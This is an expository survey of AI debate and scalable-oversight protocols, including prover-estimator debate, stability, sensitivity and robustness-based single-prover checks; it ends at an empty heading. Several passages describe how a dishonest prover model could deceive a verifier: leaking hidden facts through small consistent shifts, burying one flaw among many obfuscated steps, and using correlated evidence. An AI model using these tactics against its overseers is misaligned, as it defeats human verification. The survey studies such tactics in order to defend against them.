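A debater that wins with a correct claim may still use its arguments to pursue other aims. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The prover can show that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance is to blame, a question the verifier did not mean to settle.

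They prove that this can happen in the protocol for random oracle answers. The prover conveys a hidden fact by shifting every probability it reports slightly up or slightly down, depending on the fact. If the shifts are small enough, an honest opponent has no grounds to object, and the prover wins about as often as it would without them. But the shifts are all in the same direction, so the record reveals more about the hidden fact as the number of rounds grows. The Lipschitz condition ensures that small deviations do not affect the verdict, but it does not limit the information they carry.

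As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also let the opponent challenge the average deviation over many recent rounds. Honest sampling errors tend to cancel out in the average, while a persistent shift remains. Checking such a challenge takes the verifier more work, and the proof covers only this way of passing on information. The remedy does not make the debate confidential, and the client has to see the disputed clause anyway to ask the lawyer about it.

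## Assuming the honest side can find the flaw: obfuscated arguments and stability

An honest opponent protects the client only if it can find the error. In the contract example, the opponent can find it because it knows the lawyer's answer about every clause. But a debater can know that a claim is false without knowing which part of the argument for it is wrong.

Suppose the prover claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The prover divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, because only the smaller prime lies below the square root. The opponent can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so it knows that one subclaim is false. But the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a feasible way to find them for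 numbers of this size.

If the opponent has to pick one range to dispute, it can only guess. Suppose that, as far as either debater can tell, every range is equally likely to contain the factor. With probability 99.9% the opponent picks a true subclaim, the prover defends it successfully, and the client accepts a claim that both debaters know is false. If the opponent guesses right, the prover can divide that range into 1,000 smaller ones, and the opponent has to guess again. Repeating the debate hardly helps, because the opponent would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of picking the false range even once.

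Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They use a similar example about factoring, but they encountered the problem in experiments where people debated physics questions in front of human judges.

### Hiding one flaw among many steps

A debater can construct such arguments deliberately. Barnes and Christiano give a method in formal logic for defending a false statement $F$. The prover chooses a statement $A$ that is equally likely to be true or false, as far as anyone knows, and claims both "$A$" and "$A$ implies $F$". If $A$ is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. If $A$ is false, the first claim is false and the second is true. Exactly one of the two claims is false, and neither debater knows which. The prover can split each claim again in the same way with new unknown statements. After ten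 rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

An honest argument can look almost the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. In one honest argument from the physics debates, the debaters had written out about 30 steps and expanded less than half of the argument. Their largest disagreement about any step was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater on a step, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. They think a judge could learn to distrust the factoring argument, since finding factors is known to be hard, but they saw no comparable warning sign in the physics arguments.

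They concluded that a judge can trust two kinds of argument: those small enough that a random search would find a flaw, and those robust enough that the conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by assuming that people could check the computation step by step and that the honest side can carry it out in full. The argument about factors does not meet the second assumption, because trying every possible factor would take more than $10^{300}$ steps.

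This restriction excludes much of what a model might have learned. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a system that writes software. Under doubly-efficient debate, the system would have to document in advance why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any objection a reviewer could raise. Human experts, too, are often justifiably confident of an answer from long experience, but could not write an argument for it that a layperson could check.

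### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer require the opponent to find the flaw. Their opponent, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims, and the prover must show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator wins.

The debate has levels numbered from $d$ down to 0. At each level above 0, the prover splits the current claim into $q$ subclaims, and a public rule $M$ combines their answers into an answer for the claim. The parameter $\rho$ determines how delicate an argument the protocol allows.

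1. The prover answers the original question, and the estimator states the probability $p_d$ that the correct answer is "yes". The protocol draws a random yes or no with this probability, and the prover earns $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if the result matches its answer.
2. At level $k$, the prover says whether the estimator's probability $p_k$ for the current claim is too low ($s = 1$), too high ($s = -1$) or about right ($s = 0$). It then splits the claim into subclaims.
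3. The estimator assigns a probability to every possible combination of answers to the subclaims. The protocol draws one combination $z$ from this distribution, and the prover earns $s \cdot (M(z) - p_k)/\rho^k$.
4. The prover picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim at level $k-1$, and $p_{k-1}$ is the probability that the estimator has just given it.
5. At level 0, the oracle gives the answer $a$ to the current claim, and the prover earns $s \cdot (a - p_0)$.

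Negative amounts are losses for the prover, and the estimator loses whatever the prover earns. The payment in step 3 penalizes an estimator whose probabilities at one level are inconsistent with those at the level above. Each level is worth $\rho$ times as much as the one before, so an honest prover that catches the estimator late can make up for earlier losses.

Consider an obfuscated argument with 1,000 subclaims, all of which must be true, and suppose the oracle can check each of them directly, so $d = 1$. The original claim is false, and the estimator gives it a probability of 0. The estimator also assumes that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so it gives every subclaim a probability of 99.9%. These estimates are perfectly consistent with each other, so the prover gains nothing at level 1. At level 0, the prover picks a subclaim and says that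 99.9% is too low. It gains 0.001 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.999 if it is false. The prover therefore gains nothing on average by lying, even though the estimator never found the flaw.

### The stability condition

The same defense works against some honest arguments. Suppose all 1,000 subclaims are true, but the estimator lies and gives the same probabilities as before. The prover knows that the subclaim it picks is true but gains only 0.001, because 99.9% is almost right. With $\rho = 4$, an honest estimator would have lost $1/4^2 = 0.0625$, so the estimator does better by lying.

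The estimator loses much more from the lie if the conclusion requires only that more than 500 of the 1,000 subclaims be true, and 750 of them are. To give the conclusion a probability of 0, the estimator must give positive probability only to combinations in which at most 500 subclaims are true. In each of these combinations, at least 250 of the 750 true subclaims are marked false. Some true subclaim therefore gets a probability of at most 2/3, and the prover gains at least 1/3 by picking it. The estimator does better by telling the truth and losing 0.0625.

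Stability expresses this difference. Let $z$ be the list of correct answers to the subclaims. A step of the argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon > 0$ and every random list $z'$ in which each single answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$,

$$\Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho \cdot \epsilon.$$

Stability requires that small doubts about the subclaims create at most $\rho$ times as much doubt about the conclusion. When all 1,000 subclaims must be true, a doubt of 0.1% about each can overturn the conclusion with certainty, so $\rho$ is 1,000. In the majority example, overturning the conclusion with certainty takes a doubt of 1/3 about each true subclaim, so $\rho$ is 3. Stability applies to each step of the argument the honest prover chooses, whereas the Lipschitz condition for doubly-efficient debate limits the effect of small errors on the whole computation.

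The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition uses each answer's probability separately. Under this definition, the estimate in the estimator's defense above is close to the truth, because each of its probabilities is off by only 0.1%. Its conditional probabilities can be much further off, since it gives the last subclaim no chance of being true if the first 999 are true.

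Setting $\rho$ to 1,000 would let the honest argument with 1,000 necessary subclaims succeed, but it would shrink the reward for honesty to one millionth. Training relies on the difference in reward between true and false answers, and a difference this small would be very hard to detect.

### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

The completeness part of the theorem requires that the prover can answer every subclaim that comes up and that its argument is $\rho$-stable at every step. If both conditions hold for all but a small share of questions, an honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average in almost every debate, whatever the estimator does. If the prover has only an unstable argument, the protocol may reject a true claim.

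The soundness part needs neither condition. For every strategy of the prover, some estimator limits its average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where the estimator can make $\eta$ smaller by doing more computation. If $\eta$ is negligible, a prover that answers 90% of questions correctly earns at most 90% of what an honest prover is guaranteed. For questions of length $n$, the estimator is a circuit of size $O(q\,2^{3q} n d^2/\eta^2)$ that can also run the prover's program, and a whole debate costs $O(q\,2^{3q} n d^3/\eta^2)$ runs of the debaters' programs.

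These bounds are too large for practical use. The factor $2^{3q}$ arises because the estimator must handle every combination of answers, so $q$ must be small. To tell honest provers from dishonest ones, $\eta$ must also be smaller than $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which makes the number of steps grow at least as fast as $\rho^{2d}$. Checking every subclaim at every level takes about $q^d$ steps, so the theorem guarantees fewer steps only if $\rho$ is below $\sqrt{q}$. If $\rho = 4$, for example, $q$ must be more than 16, which puts $2^{3q}$ above $10^{15}$. The actual number of steps may be much lower, since the theorem gives only an upper bound.

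The proof also does not provide a way to find the estimator. It relies on a procedure that starts with equal probabilities for all combinations. Each step finds a test, built from the prover's strategy, that can tell the estimates from the truth, and adjusts the estimates to defeat it. The procedure ends when no such test remains. Nobody can run it, because it requires the correct answers. The proof shows only that it ends after few adjustments, so a fairly small estimator exists. Training would have to find this estimator some other way.

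The estimator is tailored to one prover, so the game works only if the estimator responds to a prover whose strategy is already fixed. If honest arguments of the required kind exist for nearly all questions, the prover in any stable outcome of such a game (a Stackelberg equilibrium) answers nearly all questions correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

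The theorem also depends on the estimator being able to use whatever the prover knows. Suppose the prover chose two primes itself, multiplied them and then claimed the product was prime. If the oracle could check the ranges directly, the prover could pick the range with the factor, say that the estimate of 99.9% was too high, and gain 0.999. In the proof, the estimator can run the prover's program, so it has access to the same knowledge. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which summarises the first version, Irving says two similar models could satisfy this condition if one can read the other's reasoning or context. He does not expect it to hold if the prover is a much stronger or very different model.

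### A simpler protocol and a matching lower bound

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether stability is necessary. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is necessary in one sense, and proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments.

Fractional block sensitivity measures how delicate a step is. Each subclaim gets a nonnegative weight, chosen so that every set of subclaims whose answers would change the conclusion if reversed together has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights, and it equals the smallest $\rho$ for which the step is $\rho$-stable. The table gives this value for the contract example when the client treats the million clauses as the subclaims of a single step.

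| Rule and the lawyer's answers | Smallest change that reverses the output | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| AND, every clause acceptable | any one clause | 1,000,000 |
| AND, one clause unacceptable | the unacceptable clause | 1 |
| Parity | any one clause | 1,000,000 |
| Majority, 700,000 acceptable | any 200,000 of the acceptable clauses | 3.5 |
| Majority, 500,001 acceptable | any one of the acceptable clauses | 500,001 |

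In the protocol, the prover splits a claim into subclaims and answers each one. The opponent calculates the sensitivity at these answers, and if it exceeds the agreed limit $\rho$, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the last level, the oracle checks the prover's answer.

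If the prover's original claim is false, reversing its wrong answers changes the conclusion, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. The opponent therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least $1/\rho$. Over $d$ levels, it has a probability of at least $1/\rho^d$ of reaching a false answer that the oracle can expose. An honest prover with a sufficiently stable argument never loses. Repeating the debate about $\rho^d \log n$ times makes it very unlikely that a false claim survives.

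For example, suppose the prover claims that 700,000 of the million clauses are acceptable and lists them, but at most 500,000 are. Then at least 200,000 of the listed clauses are unacceptable, so asking the lawyer about a random clause from the list exposes the lie with probability at least 2/7. After 14 such questions, the chance that the lie goes undetected is below 1%.

The opponent does not have to know whether any subclaim is true. It only calculates weights and picks at random. The client could do both itself, so an argument of low sensitivity does not need an able and honest opponent. For some rules the calculation involves up to $2^q$ conditions, but for a majority it gives equal weight to every subclaim that the prover calls true.

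Li and colleagues keep the stability condition but get a stronger guarantee from it. Prover-estimator debate is sound only on average over many questions, and its estimator must be adapted to the prover. Their protocol works for each individual question, and following it honestly is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

They also call the protocol instance-optimal, meaning that no other protocol can do substantially better on any particular argument. This is stronger than the impossibility theorem for oracle-aided computations, which shows only that some problem is hard for each number of queries. Suppose that every step of an argument has sensitivity at least $\rho$ and that all the final questions to the oracle are different. Then anyone who checks the argument with error probability at most $\varepsilon$ must make at least

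$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

queries. The proof extends the argument about marked strings from single answers to sets of answers. Among the sets whose reversal changes the conclusion, there is always one that a checker with $m$ queries touches with probability at most $m/\rho^d$. For the AND rule with a million acceptable clauses and an error probability of 1/3, the formula gives 333,334 queries, exactly the number from the simple version of the impossibility proof.

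The protocol needs about $\log n$ times this minimum number of queries to be almost certain of catching a lie. The minimum counts the opponent's and the client's queries together, so an opponent that already knows all the answers can still reduce the client's share to a single query, as in the parity debate. The result shows that this knowledge is necessary when the argument is delicate. The result does not apply if the oracle can do more than answer ordinary questions, or if its answers are known to follow a pattern.

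Even if sensitivity is low at each step, the protocol can require many oracle queries. Suppose an argument has ten levels, each claim rests on 99 subclaims, and $\rho$ is 4. Checking everything would take about $10^{20}$ queries. The protocol reduces this to several million, which is still a lot if a person has to answer them.

### Which arguments are stable?

A conclusion is more stable when it rests on many pieces of evidence and would survive the loss of some of them. If two thirds of the published studies support a drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4. But if only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one flawed study could reverse the result even with that many studies, so $\rho$ is 50.

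A mathematical proof usually has no such margin, because one wrong step invalidates it. Splitting it into smaller parts does not help. For a proof of 1,024 steps, the prover can claim that both halves are correct, then that both halves of each half are, and so on for ten levels. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but over ten levels these multiply to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so the protocol takes at least as much work as checking every step. The same is true of a long chain of inferences in which each step depends on the one before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a program check the mathematical parts of an argument and leaving only the less exact parts to debate.

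They also list legal arguments as stable, but some parts of a case are more stable than others. The claim that a person was at the scene may be stable because several witnesses and documents independently support it. But a conviction also requires the prosecution to prove every element of the offense, so the elements combine like the AND rule. With four elements, this step has a manageable sensitivity of 4, whereas a contract review in which a million clauses must all be acceptable has an unmanageable sensitivity of a million.

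Redundancy can make some unstable arguments stable, but only if the prover can answer the additional subclaims. In the discussion of the first version, Irving points out that without this requirement, the prover could replace any problem with its polynomial extension, as in sumcheck, and obtain as much redundant evidence as it wanted. The debaters may then have no feasible way to compute the values they need.

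Barnes, commenting in the same discussion, argued that prover-estimator debate does not solve the examples from the physics experiments. A judge could avoid false conclusions by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look similar, and the protocol rejects those too if they are unstable. She thought the debaters might have done better by looking for independent lines of evidence, but she doubted that everything a model knows has a compact and stable argument behind it. For example, a model that has learned a language from untranslated text alone may translate it correctly but have no such argument for its translation. Irving agreed and called for more experiments. Buhl and colleagues, whose safety case relies on a protocol of this kind, also list stability as an assumption.

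The verifier can tell whether an argument is formally stable, because the rule and the prover's answers are public and calculating the sensitivity requires no knowledge of the subject. It is harder to tell whether the rule is right. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on the rule at the start and that a person can easily confirm that it gives the correct conclusion when the subclaims are answered correctly. Suppose that 60 of 90 studies support a drug, but all 60 used data from one hospital that recorded the doses incorrectly. If each subclaim is only that a particular study supports the drug, every answer is true and the majority has a sensitivity of 4, but the conclusion may be false.

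A prover that wants to exploit this would look for evidence that appears independent but has a common source. An unreviewed online note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, points out that checking the items one at a time would not reveal the common source, because each item can be wrong just as rarely as independent evidence would be. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave it to experiments to determine whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence can accurately tell whether they are independent.

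## Assuming a computation that tolerates wrong answers: robustness

Without an opponent who knows the lawyer's answers, the client can only look for false ones by checking at random. This works if changing the output takes thousands of false answers instead of one. Chen and colleagues use this idea to build protocols that need only one prover, which may be dishonest.

### What counts as robust

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of its oracle answers change. If 700,000 of the million clauses are acceptable, the majority rule is ε-robust for every ε below 0.2. A single changed answer can change the output under the majority rule when exactly 500,001 clauses are acceptable, under the AND rule when every clause is acceptable, and under parity in every case. In these cases the computation is ε-robust only for ε below one in a million. Every computation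 with a million queries is ε-robust for such ε, because no answers are allowed to change.

Robustness therefore depends on the rule, the contract and the lawyer. Chen and colleagues require a procedure to be robust on every possible input, so a plain majority fails their definition if even one possible contract is closely split. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the given input, and the soundness proofs of Chen and colleagues use only this weaker condition.

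Goldwasser and Kalai relax the condition further. Their version applies only when the correct output is "no", and it requires every list of answers that leads to "yes" to contain at least a fraction ε of false ones. This is enough because soundness concerns only false claims of "yes". The AND rule meets this version when enough clauses are unacceptable, because a prover that claims "yes" has to lie about all of them. The prover has to falsify 2% of the answers if 20,000 clauses are unacceptable, but only one answer if a single clause is.

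Adaptive queries complicate the count of wrong answers. Suppose the procedure first asks whether a contract falls under consumer law. It then asks 999,999 questions about the clauses, worded for consumer or commercial contracts depending on the first answer, and returns "yes" if most of the answers are favorable. A prover can lie about the first answer and then truthfully report the lawyer's answers to the questions that follow. That single lie makes nearly every entry differ from the correct record.

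The definition therefore counts lies and ignores their consequences. Let $w = (w_1, \ldots, w_\ell)$ be any list of claimed answers, and let $q_j(w)$ be the $j$-th question that the procedure asks on input $x$ if it receives these answers. The procedure is ε-robust on $x$ if its output with the answers $w$ equals the correct output $D^f(x)$ whenever

$$\left|\{\, j : w_j \neq f(q_j(w)) \,\}\right| \le \varepsilon \ell.$$

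The consumer-law procedure fails this test if the contract would pass under one kind of law but not the other, however wide both margins are. If all the questions are known in advance, $q_j(w)$ does not depend on $w$, and the condition reduces to the simple condition about changed answers.

### Catching a false output by sampling

Suppose the procedure is ε-robust on this contract, and the prover has committed to a full list of answers that leads to a false output. More than a fraction ε of the list must be false. If the verifier picks $k$ entries at random and puts each question to the oracle, the probability that all $k$ checks miss the false entries is at most

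$$(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

For ε = 0.01, 180 checks bring this probability below 1/6, 459 bring it below 1%, and 1,375 bring it below one in a million. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the list, so 180 checks work as well for a billion answers as for a million.

For a majority, the client could sample clauses without a prover, but it would need a larger sample. Suppose it knows that either at least 51% or at most 49% of the clauses are acceptable. To tell these cases apart with an error probability of 1/6, it has to query roughly 2,300 clauses, because it must estimate a percentage precisely, whereas with a committed prover it only has to find one false entry. For small ε, the number of queries grows like $1/\varepsilon$ with the prover and like $1/\varepsilon^2$ without it. The prover also helps when the output depends on the answers in a more complicated way than a count and can't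 be determined from a sample alone.

### Committing to the list with a fingerprint

The simplest protocol of Chen and colleagues adds sampling to Kilian's protocol:

1. The prover runs the procedure and sends the verifier a fingerprint of the full list of questions and answers.
2. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint, and that the procedure, given the answers in this list, asks exactly the questions in it and returns "yes".
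3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ random entries. The prover reveals them, with evidence that they match the fingerprint.
4. The verifier puts each revealed question to the oracle and accepts if every answer agrees.

The second step is needed because the oracle can confirm an answer but not that the prover asked the right question. Suppose clause 12 is acceptable and clause 481,516 is not. In entry 481,516, the prover could write the question about clause 12 and the answer "acceptable", and the lawyer would confirm it. The client would notice the wrong clause number at once, but when a long calculation produces the questions, the verifier needs a proof that the prover carried it out correctly.

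The soundness proof relies on a stronger property of Kilian's protocol: running any prover that succeeds in the second step many times lets one extract the complete list. If more than a fraction ε of the answers in this list are false, the random checks miss them all with probability at most $1/e^2$, or about 14%. If at most a fraction ε are false, the output is still correct because the computation is robust. The theorem gives an error probability of 1/2, but a larger sample makes it as small as the verifier wants, apart from the negligible chance that the prover breaks the cryptography.

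The verifier rejects after a single mismatch, which is too strict if the prover only predicts the lawyer's answers. With ε = 0.01, the verifier makes 200 checks, and an honest prover whose predictions are right 99.9% of the time would fail at least one with probability 18%. The verifier could instead check 1,000 entries and accept up to four mismatches. It would then reject this honest prover less than 1% of the time and accept a list with 1% false answers about 3% of the time. The verifier can tolerate some mismatches because the computation is robust, so a few wrong predictions do not change the output.

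### Doing without the fingerprint

The fingerprint gives only computational soundness. For statistical soundness, Chen and colleagues use an interactive proof of proximity, a protocol in which the verifier checks a property of a long text but reads only a few places in it. If the text has the property, an honest prover can always convince the verifier. The verifier must reject with high probability if the text differs from every text with the property in at least a fraction ε of its places. The protocol guarantees nothing for a text that lacks the property but is closer than that to one that has it.

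Here the text is the true record of the computation, which consists of the procedure's queries and the oracle's answers. The property is that the record leads to the output "yes". If the correct output is "no" and the queries are nonadaptive, robustness means that the true record differs from every "yes" record in more than a fraction ε of its entries. This is the case in which a proof of proximity guarantees rejection.

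These proofs assume that the verifier can reliably look up any place in the text, but here it doesn't have the text. Chen and colleagues use a construction, published by Rothblum and Rothblum in 2020, that lets the verifier leave all its lookups until the end of the conversation. The verifier then asks the prover for the entries it needs, each containing a question and an answer. It checks the answer by asking the oracle the same question. To check the question itself, it uses Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol for ordinary programs, which works because computing a nonadaptive question doesn't involve the oracle.

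An entry that passes both checks is almost certainly the true one. The prover therefore does not have to commit to anything. The input and the oracle already determine the true record, and a prover that misreports a requested part of it will almost certainly be caught.

### Why adaptive queries break the first attempt

With adaptive queries, the verifier cannot confirm a later query without knowing the earlier answers. Chen and colleagues divide the queries into levels, so that each query depends only on answers from lower levels. An obvious idea is to add a second proof of proximity showing that the second-level queries follow from the record of the first level.

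Suppose the procedure asks one question about each of 500,000 clauses, then a follow-up about each clause whose wording depends on the first answer. The verifier requests 300 follow-up entries. The prover can change up to 300 first-level answers and so choose the wording of every follow-up question it has to show. The altered first-level record differs from the true one in at most 0.06% of its entries, so the second proof of proximity does not rule it out.

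The prover makes this choice after learning which entries the verifier has requested. It therefore has two versions available at every position, and its replies are not tied to a single record. The guarantee of the first proof holds only for a text fixed in advance. Robustness does not help here, because it protects the final output but does not cover the intermediate questions. For example, a majority at the end may tolerate 10,000 lies, while one lie makes the running count wrong. Goldwasser and Kalai make the same distinction for proofs that a prover updates as a computation proceeds.

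The repair is a checksum, which the prover sends for each level at the start. It has to give different values for any two records that are both close to the true one. For lists of numbers that differ from the true list $a_1, \ldots, a_\ell$ in at most one entry, two sums are enough:

$$\sum_i a_i \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i i \cdot a_i.$$

Two such lists differ in at most two entries, $i$ and $j$, by amounts $u$ and $v$. If the two lists had the same two sums, then $u + v = 0$ and $iu + jv = 0$, which is possible only if $u = v = 0$. Chen and colleagues use a general form of this method from error-correcting codes, with arithmetic in a finite field. It needs at most two sums per permitted change, so 20,000 sums are enough for 10,000 permitted changes.

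Each proof of proximity must now also show that the record matches its checksum. At most one record close to the true one matches, so the prover can no longer switch between versions after seeing the verifier's requests. Unlike a fingerprint, the checksum works against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it is much longer and prevents switching only between records close to the true one.

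The verifier starts with the final output and works back through the levels. The questions on the first level depend only on the input, so the protocol for ordinary programs can confirm them. The verifier permits changes of up to $\varepsilon/d$ on each of the $d$ levels, so the total stays within $\varepsilon$.

### What the protocols cost

In the table, $n$ is the length of the input, $\ell$ the number of oracle queries in the computation, $d$ the number of levels and $D$ the depth of the circuit. In the statistically sound protocols, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most $2^{-\sigma}$. $\widetilde{O}$ omits logarithmic factors, and the times also omit factors for the length of a query and the strength of the cryptography.

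| Protocol | Soundness | Adaptive queries? | Verifier's time | Verifier's queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of proximity | Statistical | No | $\widetilde{O}(\sigma(n + 1/\varepsilon + \varepsilon\ell D))$ | $O(\sigma/\varepsilon)$ | $\widetilde{O}(D)$ |
| Proofs of proximity with checksums | Statistical | Yes | $\widetilde{O}(d\sigma(n + 1/\varepsilon + \varepsilon\ell D))$ | $\widetilde{O}(d\sigma/\varepsilon)$ | $\widetilde{O}(dD)$ |
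| Fingerprint and sampling | Computational | Yes | $\widetilde{O}(n + 1/\varepsilon)$ | $O(1/\varepsilon)$ | $O(1)$ |

The honest prover runs in polynomial time in all three. For low-degree oracles, Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that does not need robustness.

The protocol with checksums saves queries only if the computation has few levels. With $d$ levels, the verifier makes at least about $d/\varepsilon$ queries, so if $\ell$ is a million and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, $d$ must be well below 10,000. If every query depends on the answer to the previous one, the computation has a million levels, and the verifier would make fewer queries by running it itself. The fingerprint protocol has no such limit, because the prover fixes the whole list before the verifier asks for any of it.

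In the statistically sound protocols, the term $\varepsilon\ell D$ makes the verifier slower as $\varepsilon$ grows, even though a larger $\varepsilon$ means a more robust computation. If the verifier reads only about $1/\varepsilon$ entries, the proof of proximity needs messages whose length grows with $\varepsilon\ell D$, and the verifier has to process them. With $\ell$ = 1,000,000, $D$ = 20 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, $\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon$ is about 200,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

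The verifier may use a smaller ε than the true one, because a computation that tolerates 10,000 wrong answers also tolerates 200. The sum is smallest near $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{\ell D}$, where both terms equal $\sqrt{\ell D}$. In the example, ε is then about 0.02% and the sum is about 9,000, but the verifier has to ask the oracle roughly 4,500 questions instead of 100. If each question takes a lawyer an hour, saving 191,000 steps on a computer takes more than two years of the lawyer's working time. The smaller ε makes sense only if the oracle answers quickly, as a database does.

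The trade-off is more relevant when a short input leads to a long computation, such as a one-line question that requires a million database lookups. If the client instead has to read a million clauses, reading them alone takes more than 200,000 steps. The sum is also at least $2\sqrt{\ell D}$, which grows with the circuit's depth $D$. If the depth is about equal to the number of queries $\ell$, this bound is about $2\ell$, and the verifier saves no time.

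### Robustness, stability and the Lipschitz condition

Two of the debate protocols also limit how much wrong answers can affect the result, but they count the errors differently.

| Condition | What changes | What it limits | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, with constant $K$ | The probability of each answer, slightly | The change in the probability that the output is "yes" | Doubly-efficient debate with random oracle answers |
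| Stability, with constant $\rho$ | The answers to the subclaims of one step, each with a small probability | The probability that the step reaches a different conclusion | Prover-estimator debate |
| Robustness, with fraction ε | A limited number of answers, completely | The output, which must not change at all | Protocols with a single prover |

Robustness implies versions of the other two conditions. Suppose a procedure makes a million queries and is ε-robust for ε = 1%, and each answer is wrong with probability at most 0.1%. The output can change only if more than 10,000 answers are wrong. On average at most 1,000 are wrong, so this happens with probability at most 10%. In general, if each answer is wrong with probability at most $\delta$, the output changes with probability at most $\delta/\varepsilon$. An ε-robust argument step is therefore $\rho$-stable with $\rho = 1/\varepsilon$.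 If the oracle's true answers are fixed and the procedure is ε-robust on every input, it also satisfies the Lipschitz condition with $K$ just above $1/\varepsilon$.

The reverse is false. A procedure could ask a million questions but return the answer to the first and ignore the rest. A small doubt about each answer then creates an equally small doubt about the output, so $\rho$ is 1 and $K$ is barely above 1. But a lie about the first answer changes the output, and 180 random checks would almost certainly miss it. In a debate, the opponent can point to the first answer. Single-prover protocols have no opponent to guide their checks, so they can reliably catch a lie about the output only if it leaves many false entries.

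### Who establishes that the computation is robust?

The protocol does not detect when a computation is not robust on its input. Suppose 499,999 clauses are acceptable, so the majority rule should return "no". By misreporting two clauses, a prover can make it look as if a majority are acceptable, and 180 random checks miss both false reports with probability above 99.9%. When they do, every check passes and the client accepts the wrong answer.

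The margin in the prover's list is not evidence by itself, because the prover can invent it. For a count, however, the client can get around this by demanding more than a bare majority, such as a proof that at least 510,000 clauses are acceptable. If the true number is 500,000 or less, the list must then contain at least 10,000 false entries, and 180 checks expose at least one with probability above 5/6. Soundness now holds for every contract, with no assumption about the margin. But the protocol is no longer complete, because an honest prover cannot prove a majority of 505,000. Li and colleagues accept a similar tradeoff in their debate protocol, where the prover loses if its argument is too sensitive.

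For more complicated rules, someone has to work out how many wrong answers it takes to reverse the output. With adaptive queries, this can be much harder than running the procedure. A wrong answer can lead to queries that the procedure would not otherwise have made, so the analysis has to consider the oracle's answers to those too.

Guan and colleagues could calculate ε exactly in their experiment with handwritten digits because the output was a majority vote. They went through all the oracle's answers, up to 67 million per image, and counted how many would have to change to alter the result. They had selected the images beforehand, taking the first 50 for which a vote with 256 answers favored the correct digit and had an ε of at least 1/8. On these images the median ε stayed between 0.30 and 0.32, and the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 oracle queries at every size. This is good evidence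 that verification takes few queries when a task is robust. The experiment does not show how often tasks are robust, or how a client could find out without collecting all the answers. Chen and colleagues list how often realistic oversight tasks are robust as a question for future experiments.

They do give a reason to expect robustness when people supply the answers. Human judgment is error-prone, so a result that depends on a few answers would mean little anyway. Under the AND rule, for example, a lawyer who wrongly rejects one good clause in a thousand will reject about 1,000 clauses in a flawless contract of a million. The procedure will then return "no", so nobody would use the rule in this form.

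But a sensible way of correcting mistakes may not make the procedure robust. The client could send every rejected clause to a panel of senior lawyers and reject the contract only if the panel agrees. This removes most mistaken rejections, but a single clause that the panel finds unacceptable still decides the result, and a prover can still hide it with one or two lies. Unreliable answers are therefore a reason to design procedures with a margin, though the procedures people need may still lack one.

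### What redundancy costs

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but they leave open how to formalize this. The effect of redundancy depends on how many answers are decisive.

Suppose 15 lawyers judge every clause, the majority decides about each one, and the contract passes only if all million clauses pass. To hide one unacceptable clause that all 15 rejected, the prover has to misreport eight of the 15 million answers, or about one in 1.9 million. With one lawyer per clause, it had to misreport one in a million. The panel protects the contract from the independent mistakes of individual lawyers, but it requires 15 times as many judgments and makes a lying prover slightly harder to catch by random checks.

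Redundancy helps more when only a few answers are decisive. In the consumer-law example, the procedure could repeat its first question 21,000 times and take the majority reply. Changing the majority would then take more than 10,000 lies, or just over 1% of all answers. The lawyer has to answer the question only once, because an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. The client can get the same protection more simply by always checking the first answer and sampling the others.

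When every clause is decisive, the additional questions have to overlap, so that each clause is covered by many of them. For example, a question could be whether a group of clauses contains an unacceptable one. For an ε of 1%, one unacceptable clause has to affect more than 1% of the answers, so the average group must contain more than 1% of the contract, or 10,000 clauses. To answer 180 randomly chosen questions, the lawyer would have to read about 1.8 million clauses, more than the contract contains. Overlapping questions save effort only if the source can answer a broad question with little work, as a laboratory can when it tests pooled blood samples.

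### Tasks that turn on one answer

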